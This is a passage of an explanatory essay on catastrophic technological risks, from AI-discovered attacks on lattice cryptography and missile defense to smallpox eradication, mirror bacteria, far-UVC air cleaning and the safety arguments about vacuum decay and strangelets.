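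Structured lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes the systems built on them faster. Two US standards use them: ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). Ryan adds that the most practical attacks before November made essentially no use of the pattern.

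Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic published four papers on lattices on November 30, 2026, with results it had found using unreleased Claude models. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 squares the attacker's work. If it takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps, a simple example of quasi-polynomial growth, the same doubling raises the work from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps, a factor of about 130,000. Making the lattices bigger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

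The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. Lean checked the proofs, which matters because errors are easy to make in this field. In 2024 a researcher announced a quantum attack on lattice problems, and other experts took about a week to find the mistake that invalidated it.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts, had received the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) finds that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than older attacks, which were already impractical. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions. The standards also increase security by adding more blocks of a fixed size, whereas the attack gains its advantage as the blocks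 get larger.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far less effort. It also recommends making each system easy to replace and combining two that depend on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. Ryan thinks organizations that already use the standards should do nothing for now, since they could easily make a mistake if they changed their systems in a hurry.

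On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organizations to speed up their transition. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the statement gives no technical details.

AI companies have told the US government about unpublished discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that officials see no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the discoveries are.

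The lattice papers suggest that long study does not make a field safe from surprises. Lattice cryptography began in the 1990s, and specialists spent years examining the standards before NIST approved them in 2024. Yet an AI system found a new way to use a known pattern. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described AI-found attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature system, and on a reduced version of the standard cipher AES. The HAWK attack took a week. Neither attack affected any system in use.

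Using the same tools, Anthropic found no improved attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers these results, together with the supporting proofs, meaningful evidence that systems built on unstructured lattices are secure. The panel also asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

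A mature civilization might prove that some of these problems are hard, which is now only assumed. Until then, replacing a broken system protects only future messages, because anyone who recorded the old ones can still decrypt them.

### Why pathogens and bombs have no such proofs

A proof rules out a class of flaws under stated assumptions, so a flaw of that class can appear later only if an assumption is false. This is an improvement because engineers can list and test the assumptions, which they can't do with undiscovered flaws. Proofs work for software because people designed the machines that run it. A processor has a limited set of instructions with published definitions, and an attacker across a network can usually only send it data.

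Nobody has a definition like this for the human body. To prove that a treatment stops every possible pathogen, biologists would need an exact account of how different people's cells and immune systems respond to any sequence of genes. Clinical trials provide good evidence about the pathogens and people they study, but much weaker evidence about a pathogen nobody has designed yet.

Physicists understand bombs much better than biologists understand the body, so they can rule out some designs. A lump of natural uranium of any size can't explode in a nuclear chain reaction, because too few of its neutrons split further atoms. But this argument covers only one material and depends on measurements of how its atoms behave. The designers of Castle Bravo were wrong about how lithium-7 would behave. For bombs that are known to work, defenders need a way to stop the explosion or survive it, because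 cities have no equivalent of a program's ability to reject a badly formed file.

Verified software could still help control dangerous equipment. Engineers might prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make any sequence on a list of forbidden ones, but they could not prove that the list includes every sequence that could start a pandemic.

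## The historical record of nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers

Nobody can prove that a city is safe from bombs or a body from pathogens, so evidence about these dangers has to come from experience, which is mixed. People have ended the natural spread of smallpox and almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but in 81 years of living with nuclear weapons they have not found a defense that could stop a large attack.

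| Danger | When it opened | State in 2026 | What closed or contains it | How it could open or reopen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Open | Fear of retaliation, treaties, scarce bomb material | It never closed |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1930s | Closed, with the ozone layer still healing | Substitutes and a worldwide agreement | Secret production |
| Smallpox | Thousands of years ago | Closed since the late 1970s | Vaccination | A laboratory escape or deliberate re-creation |
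| Mirror bacteria | Not yet | Nobody can make them | Restraint among scientists | Progress in building cells |

### Missiles that nobody can reliably stop

The nuclear danger grew much larger in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs and missiles that could carry them between continents. A defender has hours to find and shoot down a bomber, but a missile would cover the 11,000 kilometers from North Korea to Boston in about 40 minutes.

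According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the United States has spent more than $400 billion on missile defense since 1957, and none of the systems has proved effective against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles. The study covers only an attack by North Korea with one missile or ten, which would be much easier to stop than a Russian or Chinese attack. Even so, it predicts that American defenses will remain weak for the next 15 years.

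A defender can try to hit a missile at three points in its flight. The engines burn for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor rocket on land, at sea or on an aircraft must usually be within about 500 kilometers of the meeting point and launch less than a minute after sensors detect the missile. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. That leaves more time, but without air resistance a light decoy balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the two are hard for sensors to tell apart. Air resistance separates light decoys from the warhead only in the last ten seconds or so before the explosion, and a defender who waits until then can protect only a small area, such as one city.

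The United States currently relies on 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that aim for warheads in space. They hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, under favorable conditions. In every successful test, the testers had chosen a time when sunlight would make the target stand out. Any decoys were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and the testers never launched several missiles at once.

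If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of success, as in the tests, and failures are independent, four interceptors would stop a given warhead about 96 percent of the time. Against ten warheads, the system would use 40 of its 44 interceptors and still have about a one in three chance of letting at least one warhead through. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the operators know which objects are warheads. One decoy per missile would double the number of targets and exhaust the supply of interceptors.

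The Pentagon's testing office is more positive and judges that the full system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple decoys. That would be valuable against an accidental launch or a very small arsenal, but it would not eliminate the vulnerability.

Israel has had success defending against conventional rockets and missiles, but the same level of protection would not be enough against a nuclear attack. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and roughly half of them failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60 to 80 percent of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets, mostly air bases, and did little damage. If those ten had been nuclear and aimed at cities, the result would have been a catastrophe, since a single nuclear warhead over a major American city could kill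 a million people.

### From Star Wars to Golden Dome

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012) recounts how the resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, changed designs. Early proposals included a laser powered by a nuclear explosion in space. Later plans called for perhaps several thousand small satellites that would ram missiles after launch. The program cost about $30 billion and had deployed no shield when the Clinton administration ended it in 1993.

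Some supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative don't accept that it failed. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, believed that with enough money the country could have deployed the first phase of an effective system by 1993. Others credit the program with pressuring Soviet leaders and helping to end the Cold War. If they are right, the program was useful in negotiations even though missiles could still get through.

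Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, lists three conditions that Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, set for deploying a missile defense. The defense had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that countering an additional missile must cost the defender less than building it costs the attacker. Otherwise the attacker can always restore the threat at a price the defender can't match. The saturation argument's requirement of an affordable defense is essentially the same as Nitze's third condition.

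The United States is now trying again with the Golden Dome program, which President Donald Trump presented in May 2025 with the aim of "forever ending" the missile threat (Moric, 2025, *Dome of Delusion*). In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon had not published its design, so the office priced one of its own, which it called "one illustrative approach" (AP, 2026).

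Most of the money in that estimate would go to 7,800 interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains that these could engage only ten missiles at once. An interceptor has to be very close to the launch site to reach a missile while its engines are burning, and satellites in low orbit can't stay over one place. Keeping 20 interceptors within range at all times, two for each missile, therefore requires thousands elsewhere around the Earth. Thin air at that height drags the interceptors down, so each would last about five years, and the United States would need roughly 30,000 over two decades.

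The orbital layer would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once. If costs grow in proportion to the number of missiles, and an attacker can add a missile for $200 million, the defender must spend about 370 times as much as the attacker. Cheaper rockets would hardly help, because the estimate already assumes low launch prices and launches make up less than 5 percent of the total. Faster interceptors would help more, since each could cover a wider area, but attackers could respond with missiles that burn out sooner, leaving the interceptors less time.

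The budget office concludes that Russia or China could overwhelm such a system with the weapons they already have. An attacker could also avoid it by using nuclear-armed cruise missiles, underwater drones or short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast, according to the American Physical Society. A complete defense would have to stop all of these weapons, as well as any smuggled bombs.

Golden Dome is far from complete. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion, and the Pentagon aims to have a first working version by the summer of 2028 and the whole system by 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts its cost at $185 billion. His figure may differ from the budget office's because it assumes a smaller system, covers a shorter period or leaves out costs that the Pentagon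 expects other budgets to pay. In August Guetlein warned that disagreement over funding could put the program at risk.

Senators have also asked whom Golden Dome would protect. Novelly (2026), in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, reports that Senator Angus King took the cost estimates to mean that covering the whole country was "not in the cards". Some of the uncertainty comes from secrecy. The budget office was first briefed by the program only five days before it testified to the Senate in September.

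### Why deterrence leaves a state risk

Nuclear-armed countries have avoided war with one another mainly through fear of retaliation. In Bostrom's terms, this deterrence partly stabilizes the world against the vulnerability but does not remove it. Safety still depends on leaders wanting to survive, receiving accurate information and keeping control of their forces. Deterrence offers little protection against the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who may not care about retaliation. The difficulty of producing bomb material has kept these people from getting nuclear weapons.

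Missile defenses can weaken deterrence before they are good enough to replace it. A country with a partial defense might hope to strike first and then stop the few missiles its enemy had left. The enemy would have reason to build more missiles or fire them sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Russia has since announced new weapons meant to get past American defenses, and China appears to be building hundreds of missile silos. The American Physical Society points out that a missile defense encourages an arms race immediately, even though it protects people decisively only when it is nearly perfect.

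The search for a defense has also competed with disarmament. In Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all their strategic ballistic missiles within about ten years. The deal failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile defense program to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Some American strategists were relieved, because they trusted deterrence more than missile defense or a promise to disarm.

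Deterrence has held since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, but this is weak evidence that it is safe. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, there would be a 46 percent chance of getting through those 77 years without one. If it were 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be 93 percent. The peaceful record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. The difference matters greatly for the future, because at 1 percent a year the chance of avoiding nuclear war for another 500 years is less than 1 percent.

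Near misses make the lower figure harder to believe. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Another officer might have reported an attack, though his superiors could still have decided to wait.

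### Repairing the ozone layer

Refrigerators once used toxic or flammable gases. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as safe replacements, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

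Ozone depletion was a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it until it required them to phase out nearly all production of the chemicals responsible. Every country in the United Nations has joined. Chemical companies had developed substitutes that customers could afford, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. By 2022, countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals covered by the agreement. In a United Nations assessment, scientists projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

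The agreement worked because substitutes removed most of the reason to make CFCs, while trade rules and monitoring discouraged the remaining production. CFCs could still be made, and after 2012 somebody began producing one of them again. Scientists noticed in 2018 that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and others traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. Emissions then dropped. The danger can return, but slowly enough for people to notice and respond, unlike a nuclear attack or a fast epidemic.

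Luck helped too. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen noted that industry might have used bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently, instead of chlorine in these products. He thought the result could have been an ozone hole over the whole world in the 1970s, before scientists understood what was happening. Industry had chosen the safer chemistry without foreseeing the danger, and it was also luck that nuclear weapons are difficult to make.

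### Smallpox and the limits of eradication

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. The World Health Organization began an intensive campaign to eradicate it in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, far less than its benefits were worth. The campaign is the best historical example of the fifth step of the saturation argument, because health workers reached people in almost every country, including some at war.

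Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. They looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient to stop the virus from spreading. This approach suited smallpox unusually well because the disease caused an easily recognized rash, the virus had no animal host, and one vaccination gave long-lasting protection. An attacker designing a pathogen would have no reason to give it these features.

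Eradication removed smallpox from nature but left the virus in laboratories. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died after catching smallpox in a building that housed a laboratory studying it. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold official stocks. Because of advances in biology, destroying those stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone forever.

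Eradicating smallpox also made people more vulnerable to its return. Most countries stopped routine vaccination by the early 1980s, so most people alive today have no immunity. Some governments keep vaccine in reserve, and the American stockpile is large enough for the country's whole population. If smallpox returned, health authorities would know the disease and have a proven vaccine, but they would have to distribute it faster than the virus spread. Eradication protects people only as long as nobody can bring the virus back, and better technology has made that less certain.

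### A warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems often recognize microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to it. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

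"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. It recommended that nobody create one unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support work toward it. Kate Adamala, a co-author, had been working toward mirror cells and stopped because of the risk.

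Other scientists question how far the restrictions should go. Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image molecules in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror life remains a distant prospect and that broad limits could hold back useful research. Mirror molecules might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and an individual molecule can't reproduce. Scientists also don't know whether a mirror bacterium would find enough food outside a laboratory or escape every part of the immune system, and they can't find out by making one and watching what happens.

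Scientists discussed which research to restrict at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that the international community still had no plan for dealing with the risk.

The warning is good evidence for Ćirković's claim that people can identify some dangers in advance. The scientists reasoned from known biology about an organism that nobody could yet build, and they did so early enough for others to change their plans. Restraint is also easier now, while no company sells mirror bacteria and no army depends on them. It will become harder if other research makes the remaining steps easy. People who never agreed to hold back could then make the bacteria, and a technologically mature civilization could presumably make them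 at will.

### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Carl Shulman doubted that wealth alone would stop countries from building dangerous weapons, but he is more hopeful about biology. He has argued in interviews that a sufficiently rich and advanced society could make itself practically immune to biological catastrophe. Developers usually can't finish a vaccine or drug until they know which pathogen it must target. Filters, germicidal light and protective equipment don't have this limitation. A filter catches particles because of their size and motion, whatever disease they carry, and ultraviolet light damages molecules that all known microbes need.

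If he is right, defenders only need to cover the routes by which pathogens reach people, which are far fewer than the possible pathogens. Outside software and cryptography, this is the strongest case for the fourth step of the saturation argument.

Imperfect protection is also much more useful against an epidemic than against nuclear missiles. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If protection blocks 80 percent of transmission, each will infect an average of 0.6 others, and the outbreak will die out. A single initial case will lead to an average of 2.5 cases in total, including itself (1/(1 − 0.6)). A missile shield that stopped 80 percent of a thousand warheads would let 200 through, and each could destroy much of a city.

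Some of the equipment already works well. A standard N95 respirator filters out at least 95 percent of the test particles that are hardest to catch, and the best filters for buildings and reusable masks remove 99.97 percent. Ordinary germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, but a newer type, far-UVC, uses a wavelength that barely penetrates living tissue. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues found that far-UVC lamps reduced live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by more than 98 percent. In 2024 Buonanno and colleagues reported that the lamps reduced an airborne virus by more than 99 percent in a room where people were working.

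Giving all 340 million Americans a reusable respirator and spare filters would cost about $17 billion if each set cost $50, roughly one seventieth of the budget office's estimate for missile defense. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If their estimate is right, the respirators would be worth buying even if they prevented only one such pandemic in several centuries.

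Germicidal lamps have performed less well in daily life than in test rooms. In a trial published in 2025, Shoubridge and colleagues installed them in shared areas of Australian homes for older people. The lamps did not significantly reduce respiratory infections by the trial's main measure, although a further analysis found about 12 percent fewer infections each week. Residents could still infect one another in places without lamps, or through close contact, where an infected person's breath reaches someone else before the light has time to work.

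How consistently people use protection can matter more than how good the equipment is. Suppose a disease would spread from each patient to 15 others, and masks block 99 percent of transmission when both people wear them. If people wear masks during 80 percent of risky contacts, each patient will still infect about three others, nearly all during the 20 percent of contacts without masks. Better masks would barely change this. People can't always wear masks, because they have to eat, sleep and care for small children, so a society that wanted near-immunity would have to clean the air in its homes and workplaces.

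The record on maintaining defenses is not encouraging. Respirators were a decades-old, affordable technology, but the United States handed out tens of millions of them from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not replace most of them. When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals ran short, and some of the masks left in storage had expired.

AI could make attacks easier before these defenses are in place. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing concern that AI's scientific abilities could help people develop biological weapons. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those results don't prove that the models would have helped, and laboratory work remains difficult. But millions of people can start using a new model on the day of its release,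 while fitting filters and lamps in most buildings would take many years. So the attacker probably has the advantage for now, even if Shulman is right about the distant future.

His argument is also weaker for dangers that don't depend mainly on the air people breathe. Some diseases spread through insects, water or food, and a pathogen that destroyed crops could cause a famine without infecting anyone. Mirror bacteria are especially difficult because they might establish themselves in soil and plants. People could survive indoors with filtered air and protected food, but they would have to stay there for as long as the bacteria lasted outside. Today's civilization could protect only a few people this way, though an extremely rich one might be able to protect everyone.

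### Does the balance between attack and defense ever change?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that history gives little support to the frequent prediction that a new technology will give attackers a decisive advantage. Computers have become vastly more powerful since the 1970s without making networks useless. Weapons have advanced from early cannons to hydrogen bombs over the past six centuries, while the share of people killed in war has risen and fallen without a clear long-term trend. He thinks this is because the same advances usually help both sides. Better rockets and guidance systems improve interceptors as well as missiles.

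This is a good reason to distrust anyone who describes only what an attacker could do with a new invention. It also fits much of what has happened with software, where AI has helped both attackers and defenders find flaws. But deaths in war are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. Nuclear war has killed no one since 1945, even though nuclear attack had an overwhelming technical advantage over defense. Deterrence kept the weapons unused, but the death rate would look the same if effective defenses had prevented the deaths.

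Attackers can also gain an advantage when technology improves equally on both sides, if part of the defense can't speed up. Bombers in the 1950s took many hours to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, while a missile from a nearby submarine can arrive in about 15 minutes. Radar and communications have improved too, but leaders don't think or consult one another much faster than they did then. The time they need to decide once made little difference, but it can now be decisive.

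World averages also hide some of the worst outcomes. For the indigenous peoples of the Americas, one of Bostrom's historical examples, the balance changed completely within a few generations, and any later recovery in the world's population did not help them.

### What survivors can learn from their own history

Disasters that leave no observers never appear in the historical record, so people who estimate risk by counting past disasters may underestimate how likely the worst ones were. In a 2010 paper, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow".

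If half of 1,000 civilizations faced a 2 percent chance of extinction each year and the other half faced a 0.01 percent chance, about 99 of the first group and 496 of the second would be left after 80 years. All the survivors would have the same record of avoiding extinction, but about one in six would have faced the higher risk all along. Survival is some evidence of safety here, since a randomly chosen survivor probably belongs to the safer group, but it is far from enough to rule out the higher risk. Philosophers disagree about whether observers should correct further for the fact that they could not have observed their own extinction.

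This problem is smaller for disasters that leave most people alive. Historians know a great deal about the Black Death, and they would know about any comparable catastrophe in recent centuries. Near misses such as the false alarm of 1983 are also useful, because they leave witnesses and happen often enough for historians to count them.

A short historical record can mislead even without survivorship bias. Suppose that modern technology has created a 1 in 500 chance each year of a disaster that kills half of humanity. There is an 85 percent chance that 80 years would pass without one, and the death rate would look normal throughout. Yet with a population of 8 billion, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths a year, many times the number killed each year in recent wars. Tabarrok's six centuries of data are most informative about the kinds of conflict that recurred during that period. They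 cover only one lifetime with nuclear weapons and no time with cheap engineered pathogens.

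## Dangers that may have no defense, and what preventing them would take

Defenders can try to intercept a missile on its way to a city, or stop a pathogen from reaching people through air, water, food or touch. The strongest candidates for dangers where attack permanently has the advantage over defense are processes that arrive without warning and consume everything in their path. If people can start such a process and no technology can stop it, the vulnerability remains even at technological maturity, and civilization is safe only as long as nobody starts one.

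### Vacuum decay

Empty space has properties, such as the strength of the Higgs field, which gives many elementary particles their mass. Physicists don't know whether the present state of empty space has the lowest possible energy. It may be metastable, like a ball lying in a hollow halfway down a hill. Measurements of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that it is metastable, if the Standard Model of particle physics still holds at energies far beyond what anyone has tested. On the same assumption, the present state should last enormously longer than the universe has existed, unless somebody disturbs it.

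As Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, a transition in any one place would create a region of "true vacuum" that spread at nearly the speed of light and altered the effective laws of physics wherever it went. Whether such a bubble grows depends on its size. Leaving gravity aside, a bubble of radius *r* has energy

4π*r*²*σ* − (4/3)π*r*³*ε*

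Here *σ* is the energy needed for each unit of the bubble's surface, and *ε* is the energy released by each unit of its volume. In a small bubble, the surface takes more energy than the interior releases, so the bubble shrinks and vanishes. Once the radius exceeds 2*σ*/*ε*, further growth releases more energy than it uses, so the bubble keeps expanding.

Nobody could see the bubble coming, because its light would arrive at almost the same moment as the bubble. A shield would be useless, since its atoms could not survive inside. Distance would protect only civilizations roughly 17 billion light-years away or more, which the bubble could never reach because the universe is expanding.

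According to *Destroying the universe*, starting the process might take less than one kilojoule of energy, about 2 percent of what a charged phone battery holds. But the energy would have to form a precisely coordinated state of Higgs bosons in an extremely small region, and the paper finds no reliable way to make one within the Standard Model, even with arbitrarily powerful technology. Packing matter together doesn't help, for instance, because particles get heavier as the Higgs field gets stronger, which makes dense matter resist the change. A civilization that discovered new particles or forces might have better tools, but nobody can yet calculate what those would do.

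### Strangelets and the cosmic-ray argument

Strangelets, which are small clumps of strange matter, would be a slower and more local danger. Atomic nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, and strange matter would contain a third. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a strangelet could destroy the Earth only if strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, accelerators can produce negatively charged clumps of it, and those clumps react readily with their surroundings. Such a clump would attract positively charged nuclei, convert them into strange matter and grow until it had consumed the planet. Theoretical models differ widely on these properties, and nobody has observed strange matter. Even in the worst case, people living on other planets would probably survive.

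The main reassurance about both dangers is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on planets and stars for billions of years. The most energetic cosmic ray recorded, in 1991, carried about 50 joules. When such a particle hits a stationary proton, the energy available to make new particles is more than 50 times that of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. In 1983 the astronomers Piet Hut and Martin Rees used cosmic-ray collisions to argue that accelerators would not trigger vacuum decay.

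The comparison is less direct for strangelets. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at nearly the speed of light, so whatever it creates also moves fast and may pass through without reacting. Two beams that meet head-on in an accelerator can leave much slower debris. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets they produced, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Using the observed rate of exploding stars, Dar and colleagues calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an accelerator in New York, had less than a 2 in a billion chance of causing a disaster each year it ran.

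The physicist Adrian Kent (2004) shows in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the survival of a single object is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Under the most cautious assumptions in RHIC's safety report, the Moon has undergone the equivalent of about 10,000 times the accelerator's whole program. Its survival makes it very unlikely that the program is almost certain to cause a disaster. But if the program had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, the expected number of lunar disasters would be one, and the Moon would still have a 37 percent chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore can't exclude a risk that few people would accept for the whole Earth.

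### A bound that allows for survivorship

Earth's survival is even worse evidence because of the anthropic shadow, which means that observers can only find themselves where such a catastrophe hasn't happened. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that Earth would still have survived from our point of view even if vacuum decay typically sterilized a region of space every 10,000 years. They look for evidence that doesn't depend on the observers having been lucky enough to survive.

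Tegmark and Bostrom use other planets and stars as evidence about the risk from strangelets and black holes. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into either in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers see many stars more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because observers would see it destroy another planet only at the instant it destroyed them. For that risk, they instead use the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

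Suppose vacuum decay strikes a region once every *τ* years on average. The chance that the region is still intact after *t* years is *e* to the power −*t*/*τ*. If *τ* were a billion years, the region around a planet that formed 4.1 billion years before the Earth would be about 60 times as likely as ours to last until observers appeared. Most observers would then live on planets that formed much earlier than the Earth, and the Earth's late formation would be a strange coincidence. After allowing for how many habitable planets formed at each time, Tegmark and Bostrom reject any *τ* below 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence, and any below 1.1 billion with 99.9 percent confidence.

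They round the second result to at most one catastrophe per billion years. RHIC's safety report suggested that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so they divide this rate by 1,000 and put the yearly risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²).

Kent replies in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the date can't be used to estimate the risk from dangers that destroy planets one at a time. A strangelet can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so a planet that formed late is as likely as one that formed early to survive its first 4.6 billion years. The objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not its planets had formed. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in the first version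 and rely on the date only for vacuum decay.

Kent's other objection is to the division by 1,000. The RHIC report acknowledged that on sufficiently cautious assumptions the factor was only 10, which would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion a year. Kent also argues that even 1 in a trillion is not "reassuringly small", because the loss would include every future generation.

### When the safety argument is wrong

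A tiny calculated risk is only as trustworthy as the calculation. *Probing the Improbable* divides the true risk into two parts:

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is)

Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their published limit on the risk of disaster from RHIC. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent. If a mistake left a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the risk from a mistaken argument would be 3 in a million, or 1,500 times the published limit.

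Mistakes of this kind happen. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had neglected survivorship bias. The underlying theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity. Nobody has a record of reliability that could support the probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of in a talk on collider safety, as reported in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

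Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil to the end of the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause the disaster. They also recommend using several independent arguments, so that if one fails, the others still hold unless they share its flaw. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments for the safety of any black holes made at the LHC. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge and so get trapped in planets and stars when cosmic rays made them, and that any able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

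Cosmic rays also provide reassurance only about events that nature produces at least as often as people do, a condition Tegmark and Bostrom state themselves. Some conditions that people can create don't occur naturally. Physicists have cooled atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, while the radiation that fills the universe keeps most of space about 2.7 degrees above it. The coordinated state of Higgs bosons needed to trigger vacuum decay is another example, since random collisions would practically never produce it. A mature civilization would create many more such conditions and would have to judge their safety from theory alone.

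### War between star systems

Settling space protects civilization only if no danger can reach every settlement. Ćirković considers space settlement the strongest general remedy for technological risk, partly because people could test dangerous inventions far from everyone else. But Jordan Stone (2025) concludes in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that once many independent civilizations exist, somebody will eventually start a process that spreads and destroys them all.

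Suppose people settled 100 billion star systems, and experimenters in each had a 1 in a trillion chance a year of triggering vacuum decay, which is Tegmark and Bostrom's upper limit for accelerators. The chance of this happening somewhere in the galaxy would be nearly 10 percent a year, and the chance of a century without it would be about 1 in 22,000. The true risk could be zero, but a limit that seems reassuring for one planet doesn't rule out near-certain disaster within a century for a settled galaxy.

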